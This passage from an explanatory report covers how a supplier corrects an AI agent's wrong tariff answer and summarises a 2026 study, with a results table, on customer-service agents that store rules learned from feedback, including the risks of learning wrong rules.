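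4. **Put them right.** A household that charges its car with 40 kilowatt-hours pays 80p more each time than the agent said. At two charges a week, that comes to £14.40 over nine weeks. A customer who chose Night Saver because of the answer may have lost more, and may want to leave the tariff. The message should give the wrong rate, the right rate and what the supplier will do about the difference. Customers with a deadline or a planned payment should hear first.

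5. **Report where required.** Compliance staff decide whether the regulator needs to know, and write down their reasons even if they decide it doesn't. A wrong answer can be a breach in itself, as the CFPB has repeatedly found in cases where US financial firms gave customers inaccurate information.

6. **Add a test.** The customer's original wording becomes a test case with 11p as the answer, and the supplier runs it whenever the model, the instructions or the documents change. It should also look for other expired pages, because whoever missed this one may have missed more.

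The third step is possible only if the logs record which version of each document the model received. A firm should check before launch that they do, since it can't reconstruct the information later.

### Agents that learn from feedback

The agent could also learn from every correction staff make. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested this on the 97 tasks of the simulated bank, Rho-Bank. They work for The Memory Company, which develops the memory system they used. After each conversation, the agent writes a short rule of the form "when the customer wants this, do that". Later agents can search the stored rules alongside the bank's documents, so the model doesn't have to change.

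The agents attempted each task four times. Some received feedback only on whether the result was right or wrong, while others also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

| Model and feedback | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks completed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, right or wrong only | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, with corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
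| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

The rules also helped a different model. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts when it could read the rules that Sonnet 5 had stored, a higher rate than with its own rules. A firm that changes its model may therefore be able to keep using the rules that the old one stored.

The gains came from repeating the same tasks. On the first attempt, Sonnet 5 completed 26 tasks with memory and 22 without, too small a difference to count as an improvement, even though the memory was already accumulating lessons from other tasks. By the fourth attempt, it completed 48 with memory. This is useful because banks get the same enquiries repeatedly, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent gets better at tasks it hasn't seen before.

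The feedback in the experiment was also always correct. Tablan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can be late, missing or wrong, but they did not test how the agents would perform with such feedback. One signal they suggest is whether the customer accepted the solution. The household with the £1,250 back bill owes £750, but if the agent says it owes nothing, the household will happily accept. The agent could then store the rule "when a bill covers 20 months, cancel it" and give the same wrong answer to everyone with such a bill.

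Staff corrections can also be wrong. If a supplier stores 200 corrections a month and 2% are wrong, the agent gains four wrong rules each month, and each may affect many customers. A correct rule can also do harm if the agent applies it to a case that only looks similar. With corrections, Sonnet 5 failed all four attempts at six of the 40 tasks it had sometimes completed without memory. Chance could explain most of these failures, since Sonnet 5 had completed five of the six tasks only once, but it had completed the sixth in three of four attempts.

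Tablan and colleagues built in several safeguards. The agent can't store anything during a conversation. If it learns only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but must not guess the right action. Software rejects any rule that omits an amount or product name given in the verified solution, and the bank's documents take priority over stored rules. However, no person reviewed the rules.

A firm that answers real customers should add a review of each proposed rule before the agent uses it. The owner of the policy can approve the rule, give it a source and an end date, and rerun the tests for similar cases. The logs should also record which stored rules the agent used in each conversation, so that if a rule turns out to be wrong, staff can delete it and find every customer it affected.
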